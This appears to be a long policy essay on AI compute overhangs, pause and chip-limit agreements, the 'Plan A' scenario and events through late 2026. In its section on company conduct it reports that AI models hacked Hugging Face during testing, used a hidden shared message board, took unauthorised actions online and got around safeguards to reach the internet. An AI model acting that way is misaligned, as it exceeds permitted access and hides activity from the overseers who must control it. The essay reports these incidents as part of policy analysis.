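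Inspectors' work may also get harder during a pause. Scher and Thiergart put the power needs of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and say that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, a hidden site with the same computing power would need only about 51 megawatts after two years. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced may be impossible to trace, and concludes that inspectors couldn't entirely rule out a hidden facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. Better tools could offset this, but Gan assumes that the cost of monitoring stays constant throughout the pause. He also assumes that there are no false alarms, though a false alarm could restart a race between two countries that had both complied. On the other hand, his model covers only one round of decisions, and governments that expected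 to renew the agreement repeatedly would have more to lose by cheating.

### If chip growth stopped too

The response window shrinks because the follower's research capacity grows. If both countries stopped adding compute when the pause began, and nothing else made secret research faster, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months no matter when the cheating started. That is more than twice the critical window, so the agreement could last as long as those conditions held. If they stopped adding compute a year into the pause, the catch-up time would stay at about ten months, which is still long enough. The stock of unused chips would also stop growing, so either country would have fewer to use if the agreement broke down.

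Weaker measures add some time but don't stop the decline. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion, which better security at the leader's AI companies might achieve, lengthens it to 14.9 months.

A cap on chips would also have to cover secret factories, and it wouldn't stop people from finding better methods. Gan's measure of research capacity grows only with compute. In his example, compute quadruples each year and research capacity doubles. If chips stopped accumulating but better methods made each one three times as productive for research every year (the slow end of the range Barnett cites), research capacity would still grow about 1.7-fold a year. The response window would shrink about four-fifths as fast as before, unless the agreement also limited research on methods.

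## Should a slowdown stop the software or the chips?

Governments could try to freeze both chips and software, much as Scher and colleagues propose in MIRI's draft treaty. But if governments want AI to keep improving slowly, they have to let at least one of the two advance. The most detailed plan of this kind lets chips accumulate while regulators hold back the software. Its designers accept a very large overhang and rely on a threat to destroy the chips if the agreement fails.

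### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's team of forecasters, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China reach superintelligence safely. The team recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, rather than predicting it. It gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years compared with the team's default scenario, in which it arrives in about 2030.

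| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and start to bring their chips under joint inspection |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models in audited data centres, and both countries raise the ceiling on capability at the same rate |
| 2035 to 2040 | Development pauses at about the level of the best human experts, while huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment |
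| 2040 | Governments hand trusted AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

The two countries would not have to trust each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that they would control sales of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to sites that the rival's auditors could visit, much as under MIRI's treaty. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment needs another year or two of development, and Kokotajlo expects it to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

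Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. A group of participating governments, the Consortium, would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

### Why let compute grow?

AI Futures Project wants most of the improvement in AI to come from compute because methods are easy to copy. A government with a secret project can use any published algorithm, but it can't copy a data centre in the same way.

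In the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and companies use roughly half of them for AI research. The team estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that rule, the secret project, with a two-hundredth of the companies' research compute, would need about forty times as long to make the same progress. Astral Codex Ten reports a shorter estimate, in which the project could give China a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade, presumably because it could borrow other people's methods.

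Hidden chips also matter less as the open data centres grow. If the world's stock grew 10,000-fold by 2040, roughly as the team's growth rates imply, those 500,000 hidden chips would fall from 1/400 of the total to 1/4,000,000.

Extra compute may make AI safer. A company with plenty of chips can improve its models by making them larger, while still having them write out their reasoning in words that people can check. If chips are scarce, it has more reason to try efficient designs such as "neuralese", in which a model reasons in numbers that nobody can read.

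The chips would also run AIs that do alignment research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that humans without AI help probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs of human ability, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do it in a few years. The same AIs would make countries rich enough to pay every citizen a large dividend, which might help keep voters in favor of the agreement.

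Holding back the software could be harder than building the data centres. The team expected companies to do less research once they had to share it with competitors. But according to a commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, one of the team, later conceded on a podcast that the slowdown would depend mostly on regulators. Another commenter imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its model more pleasant to use. The model also seems slightly smarter, but no benchmark confirms it. By the time American officials have raised the matter with Indian officials, companies elsewhere have copied the technique and the heads of government have other disputes to settle. The commenter doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress more than twofold.

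### The dry-tinder calculation

Tom Davidson raised the overhang as a problem when he read a draft of Plan A, and set out the arithmetic in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. In the team's projections, compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years of fivefold growth multiply compute by roughly 100 by the start of 2033. One more year at that rate, followed by six at about 0.2 orders of magnitude, multiplies it by roughly 100 again by 2040.

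If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, the speed-up from a *C*-fold increase in compute is

5^(log₁₀ *C*), or about *C*^0.7.

If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion that followed would therefore be 25 times faster than one in 2030, and progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and the same progress would take less than a day.

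The result is sensitive to the exponent relating research speed to compute. In Gan's model of a pause, research speed rises only with the square root of compute. The table applies both rules, with unrounded growth rates, to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Deal collapses at the start of | Compute relative to 2030 | Duration under the fivefold rule | Duration under the square-root rule |
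|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5 | 118 days | 163 days |
| 2032 | 25 | 38 days | 73 days |
| 2033 | 126 | 12 days | 33 days |
| 2034 | 630 | 4 days | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 4 days |

Under both rules, most of the lost time is lost in the first three years. A cap on chips that began in 2034 would save very little of it.

Compute may not grow this quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time needed to build a cluster. OpenAI's stock of compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate from 2030, an explosion in 2033 would last about 70 days under the fivefold rule. Plan A assumes faster growth partly because AIs and robots would do much of the construction.

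The shortest durations are also hard to believe because some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available. This limit is less of a problem for an explosion lasting several weeks, which would still leave governments little time to respond.

Unused methods would build up along with chips, because companies would go on publishing ones that the Consortium had forbidden. A country that abandoned the deal could then adopt all of them at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion by themselves. Another concern, from the backfire model described earlier, is that an AI that reaches expert level through sheer quantity of chips leaves more room for better algorithms.

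Whether this is a good reason to reject Plan A depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Davidson points out that if AI is 99% likely to cause human extinction anyway, a faster explosion can't make matters much worse. But if the risk of extinction without Plan A was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, the chips that accumulated during the deal could cause one.

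### Mutually assured compute destruction

Kokotajlo wants any collapse of the deal to return the United States and China to where they started. Under *mutually assured compute destruction*, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and bomb the data centres. Both would still have chips in storage, in proportion to what they owned before the deal.

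Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier proposed a broader version called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. In Plan A, the countries agree beforehand to put their data centres where sabotage would be easy.

Davidson doubts that inspectors would discover a breach soon enough. If they took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if it was only half finished, the cheating country could copy its models and methods out of the data centres before they were bombed, then rebuild with a head start. The country might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring system. Davidson wants all AIs to refuse this kind of work, but admits that people trying to strengthen the monitoring would need similar research.

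The rival would then have to act quickly against a country that had prepared for the attack. The cheating country might have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and have troops ready to fly in and defend its data centres. Forbidding each country to keep forces near its own data centres would help. A third power would complicate enforcement, since some of Europe's data centres would presumably be within China's reach and others within America's. Neither China nor America could then stop Europe alone, and Europe and China could race ahead together.

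Davidson worries most that the rival would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each country holds back for fear of retaliation. In Plan A, the same fear would protect a country that cheated. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying American data centres would mean losing its own. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could soon replace what it had lost. By the late 2030s, the destruction could extend to most of both countries' physical economies. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and Davidson expects far more resistance to blowing up the factories that make them.

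The team's figures for 2040 give China another reason to hesitate. The United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, but the United States has 80% of the stored chips and China has only 8%. Mutual destruction would reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. On these figures, carrying out the threat would improve the United States' relative position, so it may deter China more than it deters the United States. An American government might even be tempted to claim a breach that hadn't happened.

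Davidson thinks one possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems launch the attack as soon as they detect a violation. Leaders could no longer hesitate, but they also couldn't stop an attack triggered by a false alarm, and they could lose most of their economy as a result.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo spoke of one or perhaps two orders of magnitude more compute after a collapse, which by the team's rule means an explosion 5 to 25 times faster. That matches Davidson's figure for 2033 but not for 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15% and likens it to Russian roulette, but he defends the plan because he thinks every alternative he knows of is worse.

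### Is it a complete deal?

Another critic, writing on LessWrong, thought AI Futures Project's deal was incomplete. Each country could see what the other was training and could destroy its data centres, but they would have no agreed way to decide which kinds of training to allow. In the story, leaders bargain and threaten one another until most countries, weighted by their bargaining power, agree that a practice is unsafe. If that fails, the only penalty left is to destroy data centres. Governments usually sign agreements so that they can settle disputes without testing who is stronger, as members of the World Trade Organization do.

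The critic also thought a breach would be hard to recognise. Radar can detect a missile launch, but evidence of a forbidden AI project would come from experts who often disagree. Each government would worry that its rival might carry out the threat for some unrelated advantage, perhaps because its economy depended less on AI chips. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present race, and that the team would gladly adopt a better one.

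A country might be able to impose a milder penalty by withholding the encrypted messages from one of its rival's data centres for a week, which would be costly but would destroy nothing. Penalties of that size would suit a dispute about a single training method, but they would do little against an intelligence explosion already under way.

The countries would also have to agree on how much of its lead the United States would give up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms that would attract China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Davidson shares some of this concern. If the deal collapsed and nobody carried out the threat, China would enter the race with better methods and a much larger share of the world's chips than it has today.

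### Limiting the chips instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the agreement collapsed, companies would have about as many chips as when it began. Under Gan's equations, the agreement would also last longer.

A commenter who had worked on the *AI 2040* website for months preferred a similar scheme. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let research continue, since researchers with fewer chips make slower progress. The commenter guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years, but gave no calculation.

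Others would go further and dismantle the supply chain. One commenter on AI Futures Project's plan proposed destroying a large share of existing GPUs, the factories that make them and the machines that print their circuits. The commenter also proposed breaking up the companies' engineering teams so that their joint expertise would be lost. If the agreement later failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give diplomats time to revive it.

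China's attempt to make its own extreme-ultraviolet machines somewhat supports that estimate. Another commenter said it began in about 2019 and cited a Reuters report that engineers finished a prototype in 2025 and hoped to produce working chips by 2028. Those engineers had help from former ASML employees and could buy parts from an industry that still existed. But countries that had dismantled their factories would have people who remembered how to run them.

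A co-author of Plan A replied that dismantling the chip supply chain might be as good as the plan or better. The co-author's main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs, which would be minor while chips were plentiful, might become the most advanced in the world if everyone else had given up their chips. By 2040, its researchers might have made their methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research.

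The commenter was less afraid of such a project. Its GPUs would mostly wear out after about five years, and the commenter put the chance that spies would find it at more than 70%. Even if it succeeded, its AI would have no robot factories or giant data centres to take over. But under Plan A, a country that had secretly built an AI could use it to seize a few per cent of the enormous open clusters, then connect the AI to an industrial economy run by robots.

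These are guesses, but they show that the choice depends on which kind of cheating governments fear more. Chip limits make a small hidden project more powerful relative to everyone else. If governments let chips accumulate, a country that takes over its own monitored data centres becomes much more dangerous.

### Starting with software

Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start with software because that choice would be easier to reverse. If researchers found they couldn't trust neuralese models, governments could allow more data centres and companies could go back to larger models with readable reasoning, though building them would take time. If governments started with chips and found inspectors couldn't detect a breach quickly, they would have to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world.

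Nate Soares's hope for Plan A faces the same difficulty. According to the blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares doubts that the plan would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development. Leaders persuaded in 2036 would have far more to shut down than they had in 2030.

But Barnett's ratings suggest that methods are even harder to take back than chips. Under Davidson's approach, companies would keep finding better methods, and each one that leaked would make every hidden chip more useful. He would respond by tightening security, designing software for particular chips so that it runs badly on others, and favouring methods that work well only with a lot of compute.

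Some algorithmic improvements do help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the transformer with the older LSTM design. Switching to the transformer had the same effect as using about 6 times as much compute in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 28 times as much at 10¹⁷. A small group would therefore gain less than a large company from copying the transformer.

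This protection is weaker against a government. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a government with 500,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days. It could use almost any method that works at the scale of recent leading models. It would fall behind only if legitimate companies moved on to much larger runs, which they could do under Plan A but not under a ban on new chips.

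A method that needed very little compute would be dangerous under either approach. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thought such breakthroughs were rare. But if one occurred under Plan A, people could run it on thousands of times more chips than under the other approach.

Software-first development is also less safe in one respect, because companies would have to learn to control neuralese earlier, with help from weaker AIs. Davidson calls the safety advantage of larger, more readable models "a big deal", but thinks researchers will have to make neuralese safe eventually unless governments ban it forever. He still leans towards limiting chips first, because that would let governments test their monitoring and shutdown systems before either country had enough compute for an explosion to finish within days.

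## Would governments and companies impose limits later?

Limits on chips and software work only if governments impose them and keep them in force for years. Even if the plans for containing an overhang are technically sound, governments might not carry them out.

### A pause with gaps and a hurried end

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, distinguished the pause that campaigners would impose if they could from the one that governments would probably adopt. She expected the governments' version to leave out important countries, since each could gain economic and military advantages by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating. She expected it to leave out hardware research too, which is politically harder to stop because GPUs have many other uses. She also thought the pause would end quickly. Pressure to lift it would grow as countries outside it caught up, making a gradual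 ending difficult.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* estimates the overhang from a pause using the price of GPUs. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. During a three-year pause it would grow only about 2.3-fold, but the overhang would be 16-fold if the total computing power of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year. On these figures, most of the overhang from a short pause comes from companies buying more chips. A government could prevent much of it by limiting purchases or new data centres, without restricting hardware research.

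Belrose argued that even ending a pause gradually would not fully solve the problem, because the hardware that companies could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. This is true if the limit eventually rejoins the old trend. After a ten-year pause, permitted hardware would have to improve 256-fold during a ten-year phase-out, doubling every 15 months instead of every 30. If the limit rose only at the old rate, permitted hardware would not improve unusually fast, but it would never catch up with the old trend. Heninger found that governments rarely remove a ban completely, so an abrupt ending is somewhat less likely than Belrose assumed.

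Critics replied that nobody wanted a few countries to pause for a while and then resume, and that a limited pause was a stopgap while governments negotiated something stronger. Belrose answered that calling it a stopgap wouldn't bring about a global agreement. One reader pointed out that a cap set slightly below AGI might never need lifting, because better methods could reach AGI within it. There would then be no sudden surge of larger training runs.

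Supporters of a moratorium cited the international bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as precedents. An opponent offered to bet $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology that governments had effectively banned in the past 150 years. But CFCs had substitutes, and human cloning had no large industry behind it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer comparison, but it let five countries keep the weapons they already had. A cap on AI that left existing models in use would be a similar compromise.

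### The politics that Plan A assumes

Friedman thinks AI Futures Project's Plan A begins by assuming the political change it would need. He notes that the project itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is the same every year and the agreement starts in 2029, it has about a one-in-four chance of failing between 2033 and 2039. By Davidson's arithmetic, an intelligence explosion would then take 12 days or less.

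In the plan, Chinese leaders agree to a deal once they understand what superintelligence could do. Friedman replies that they might understand this and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control. A shared project would expose military research and could weaken the Communist Party's power at home.

The American side is no simpler, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear property claims, and the Senate has to consent to treaties. Friedman says the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with the United States suddenly directing industry as China does and China opening itself to auditors as the United States might. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also demand concessions for their cooperation.

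Better monitoring wouldn't solve all of these problems. Inspectors can discover whether a country is complying, but the country may still lose its reason to comply as power shifts, which is also how agreements fail in Gan's model. Plan A also requires governments to account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power roughly three years after starting with immature prototypes.

Friedman would begin with smaller commitments, such as hotlines, shared tests for dangerous abilities and limited inspections of civilian data centres. These wouldn't contain an overhang, though inspections would help governments measure one. His criticism is weaker against the plan's designers than it first seems, because they recommend the plan without expecting it to happen. It applies more strongly to anyone who opposes early scaling on the grounds that governments could contain an overhang later, but who doesn't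 explain why they would.

### Does stopping get harder as AI improves?

Some supporters of an immediate pause think later limits would be even harder to impose. AI that could do most human work would be worth so much that companies would lobby to keep developing it. It would also help small groups do research that now takes a large team, so secret projects would be harder to find. A company deciding whether to stop would have to weigh a certain loss of revenue against a possible disaster, which would give it a strong incentive to underestimate the risk. The economy might also change so much that plans made beforehand no longer applied.

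If AI took people's jobs, public anger could have the opposite effect, and voters might demand limits they would not have supported earlier. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, the 2023 defence of OpenAI's position, relied on regulators responding to events in a similar way. Between 2023 and 2026 AI became far more capable, more valuable and less popular, so those years are a partial test of both predictions.

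### What companies did

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies agreed. Anthropic later promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when pausing would most weaken its competitive position.

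Companies became more cautious that summer. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi describes a debate that began with a letter urging preparations for a possible slowdown. The debate intensified when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI discovered only then that models in training had been using what amounted to a shared message board for months.

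OpenAI halted some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic had followed by 2 September, after agents in testing environments took unauthorised action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Later that month, an OpenAI model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and said the pause hurt its competitive position.

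Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" because work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. Altman publicly agreed. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the state of the art before using it for research into more capable models.

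Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. In an October document for prospective investors, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. False statements in such a document carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something. But the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November, and it will decide for itself when its safety work is good enough to continue. Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and smaller research projects are continuing.

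The delay also creates hardly any overhang. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the run a company can afford grows by about 20% in six weeks. Companies have stopped briefly after accidents, and at least one has delayed a large run without an accident, but this doesn't show that they would leave a 16-fold overhang unused while facing competitors.

Commercial pressure against a longer delay is growing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Companies also can't simply agree to slow down together, because competition authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

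Amodei therefore wants Congress to make the rules compulsory. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says his proposals would let regulators block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. The wait would limit the use of an overhang that early scaling can't remove, the chips that become free to run copies of a model as soon as its training ends. During the wait, those chips could still serve customers, but they couldn't lawfully run thousands of automated researchers to improve the next model. Regulators would have to decide which research counted as safety work, and the same experiment can often serve both safety and capabilities research.

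Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do over caps on compute. Unlike a compute cap, a capability threshold covers a model that becomes dangerous through better methods. But companies could keep buying chips while they waited for permission, so a threshold that held them back would also create an overhang.

OpenAI made a similar proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would need stronger safeguards before their systems crossed each threshold, which is a form of staged scaling. UA.News points out that OpenAI didn't specify what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

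### What governments did

President Trump was sceptical of the calls to slow down, and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. A few days earlier, after he met Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These could help build trust, but neither country agreed to limit its AI development.

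American chip policy has changed direction twice in about a year. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to remove from the annual defence package a bill that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. That December the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

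The second change came in November, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. This followed a New York Times report in late October that American intelligence officials had concluded that a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. Her former company, Megaspeed, was already facing allegations that it had helped China obtain restricted chips.

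At about the same time, on 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the defence package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The package had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires exported AI chips to have location tracking or another check that they stay where they should |
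| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and restricts remote use of advanced chips |
| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the White House had discussed the bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the package because he wanted the defence money. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an AI safety advocacy group, said the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass was as high as 65%.

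If the bills pass, governments will have one of the tools they need to measure an overhang abroad. But the tracking rule covers only exported chips, and most AI computing power is in the United States. The rule also doesn't limit the size of training runs. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found further weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. Inspections were only one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose, they didn't have to be unannounced, and the department had up to a year to impose the requirement.

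Nvidia's response to the bill is a reason to be careful with claims that monitoring can't work. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia had privately told the bill's sponsor that tracking was feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to install software that can report where its chips are.

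The other two bills would probably make an agreement with China more stable but harder to reach. In Gan's model, an agreement lasts longer when the follower has fewer chips, because the follower needs more time to catch up. But Friedman warns that China would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage as containment and might refuse to sign it.

Voters have shown more interest in restraint than Trump has. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their vote. Local voters had also rejected almost every data centre on the ballot. Data centres have proved a much easier target than the hardware research Belrose had in mind, because many of the burdens fall on the people who live near them. Those people's opposition shrinks a future overhang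 even if they don't care about superintelligence.

Turning that mood into limits on training would be harder. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. A reader of the AI Futures blog, discussing how a president might act without Congress, noted that no American statute explicitly mentions training runs or caps on capability. The president could try to stretch emergency or wartime laws, but nobody has used them to slow a technology, and the Supreme Court has recently read one of them narrowly.

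Congress is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. An early version of the Chip Security Act dates from May 2025, so even a modest, bipartisan tracking rule had taken 19 months to get this far. Another year for the Commerce Department would bring the total to more than two and a half years, and a fast takeoff would be over long before then. If governments are to limit AI during takeoff, they will need most of the laws and inspectors in place before it starts.

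### Altman's chip plan

Critics also doubt that the companies warning about overhangs are trying to prevent them. In February 2024, a year after Altman cited the risk of an overhang as a reason for short timelines, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for chips. Fortune (2024) calculated that this was 13 times worldwide chip sales in 2023. Gartner now expects the whole AI industry to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030.

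Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* argued that Altman's plan to make far more chips contradicted his essay. The essay relied on scarce compute to keep takeoff slow, and the plan would remove that scarcity.

A defender could answer that chips never stand idle if companies use them as they arrive. One commenter added that chips designed for today's models might be unsuitable for a very different kind of AI. Another replied that the factories making those chips could also make general-purpose ones, and that a larger supply of specialised chips would free existing factories to make general-purpose chips too.

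The second commenter offered two thought experiments. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years, AGI would arrive twenty years later but takeoff would be no faster. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight, AGI might arrive the next day, without a slow takeoff first. Bringing AGI forward therefore slows takeoff only if something the AGI needs stays scarce. In Altman's essay the scarce resource was compute, and his chip plan would have made it plentiful. A factory begun before AGI and finished during takeoff would supply chips at the worst possible time.

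None of this refutes the overhang argument. Someone who believed it could, without contradiction, favour large training runs on existing chips and oppose new chip factories. But OpenAI wanted both early scaling and more chips, so its conduct is poor evidence that fear of an overhang drove its decisions.

### If nobody slows down later

If governments and companies are unlikely to impose limits later, the case for containing an overhang is much weaker. In the inequality used to compare the two sides, being more pessimistic about politics means setting *q*, the chance that containment fails, closer to 1.

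But it also lowers *p*, the chance that an overhang arises. Without a cap, there are no held-back training runs to release. This kind of overhang arises only if governments are strong enough to impose a limit but too weak to maintain it or end it gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a cap ending abruptly is one minus the chance that governments impose one. If they have a 5% chance of imposing a cap, the chance of a cap followed by a sudden release is about 5%. It rises to 25% if they have a 50% chance, then falls back to about 5% if they have a 95% chance. Belrose's warning matters most in the middle of that range. It has less force for someone who thinks governments will never restrain AI, though chips left idle because methods lag behind hardware could still cause trouble without a cap.

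Pessimism about politics hurts the early-scaling side as well. Early scalers can regain lost time if takeoff slows by itself, or if people slow it deliberately. The earlier condition, *v* × *b* > *a*, compared the *a* months lost before takeoff with the *b* months added to it automatically, each worth *v* earlier ones. Now add a deliberate slowdown of D months, with a chance *r*₁ of happening after early scaling and *r*₂ after slower development. Early scaling pays if

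*v* × [*b* + (*r*₁ − *r*₂) × D] > *a*.

If nobody will impose limits, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are both zero, and the early scaler is left with only *b*. Modestly raising the chance of limits doesn't help much either. Suppose early scaling gives up 36 months and raises the chance of a twelve-month slowdown from 30% to 40%. The expected gain is 1.2 months. If takeoff isn't automatically slower, each month gained has to be worth 30 of the months given up for early scaling to break even.

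Events since 2023 give little reason to think that early scaling makes later limits any more likely. Companies and voters became more willing to restrain AI as it grew more capable and caused more trouble. But slower development would eventually have produced similar systems, and people could have reacted to them the same way.

Containment and a late slowdown are also different political tasks. A government that already has a cap and inspectors can continue using them, though it has to resist pressure to allow the idle chips to be used, but one that has allowed unrestricted scaling has to pass laws, find the chips and negotiate with rivals while takeoff is under way.

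The early-scaling case therefore relies mainly on takeoff slowing by itself. Belrose gave two reasons to expect that. A model's abilities grow much more slowly than the compute used to train it, so each further improvement takes more compute. And a re-analysis of abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in language models found that they had grown gradually. These are reasons to expect smooth progress from adding compute, but they give less reason to expect it from AI that improves AI methods, since a better method can produce the next improvement without more chips.

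Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer. He wants a mandatory waiting period because he thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successor. In 2023, OpenAI hoped that a shortage of spare compute would slow takeoff. By the end of November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for rules to slow it.

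## Which choice keeps more options open?

Nobody knows whether governments would impose such rules in time, and nearly every other estimate in the dispute is just as uncertain. Under this much uncertainty, being able to change course later has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*. Both sides say their approach preserves it. Opponents of early scaling argue that countries that hold back can still speed up. Supporters argue that countries that scale early will know more when they have to decide, and will have fewer idle chips to worry about.

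### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government can dam a valley and earn 50 from the electricity. Left alone, the valley is worth either 20 or 70, with equal chances, and a survey will show which within a year. The valley is worth 45 on average, so an ordinary comparison favours building the dam. But the government could wait for the survey, losing 3 in electricity if it then builds. If the valley is worth 20, the government builds and earns 47. If it is worth 70, the government leaves it alone and keeps the 70. The average result is 58.5, which is 8.5 better than building at once. Waiting is better because the government can still build the dam later but can't restore the valley after flooding it.

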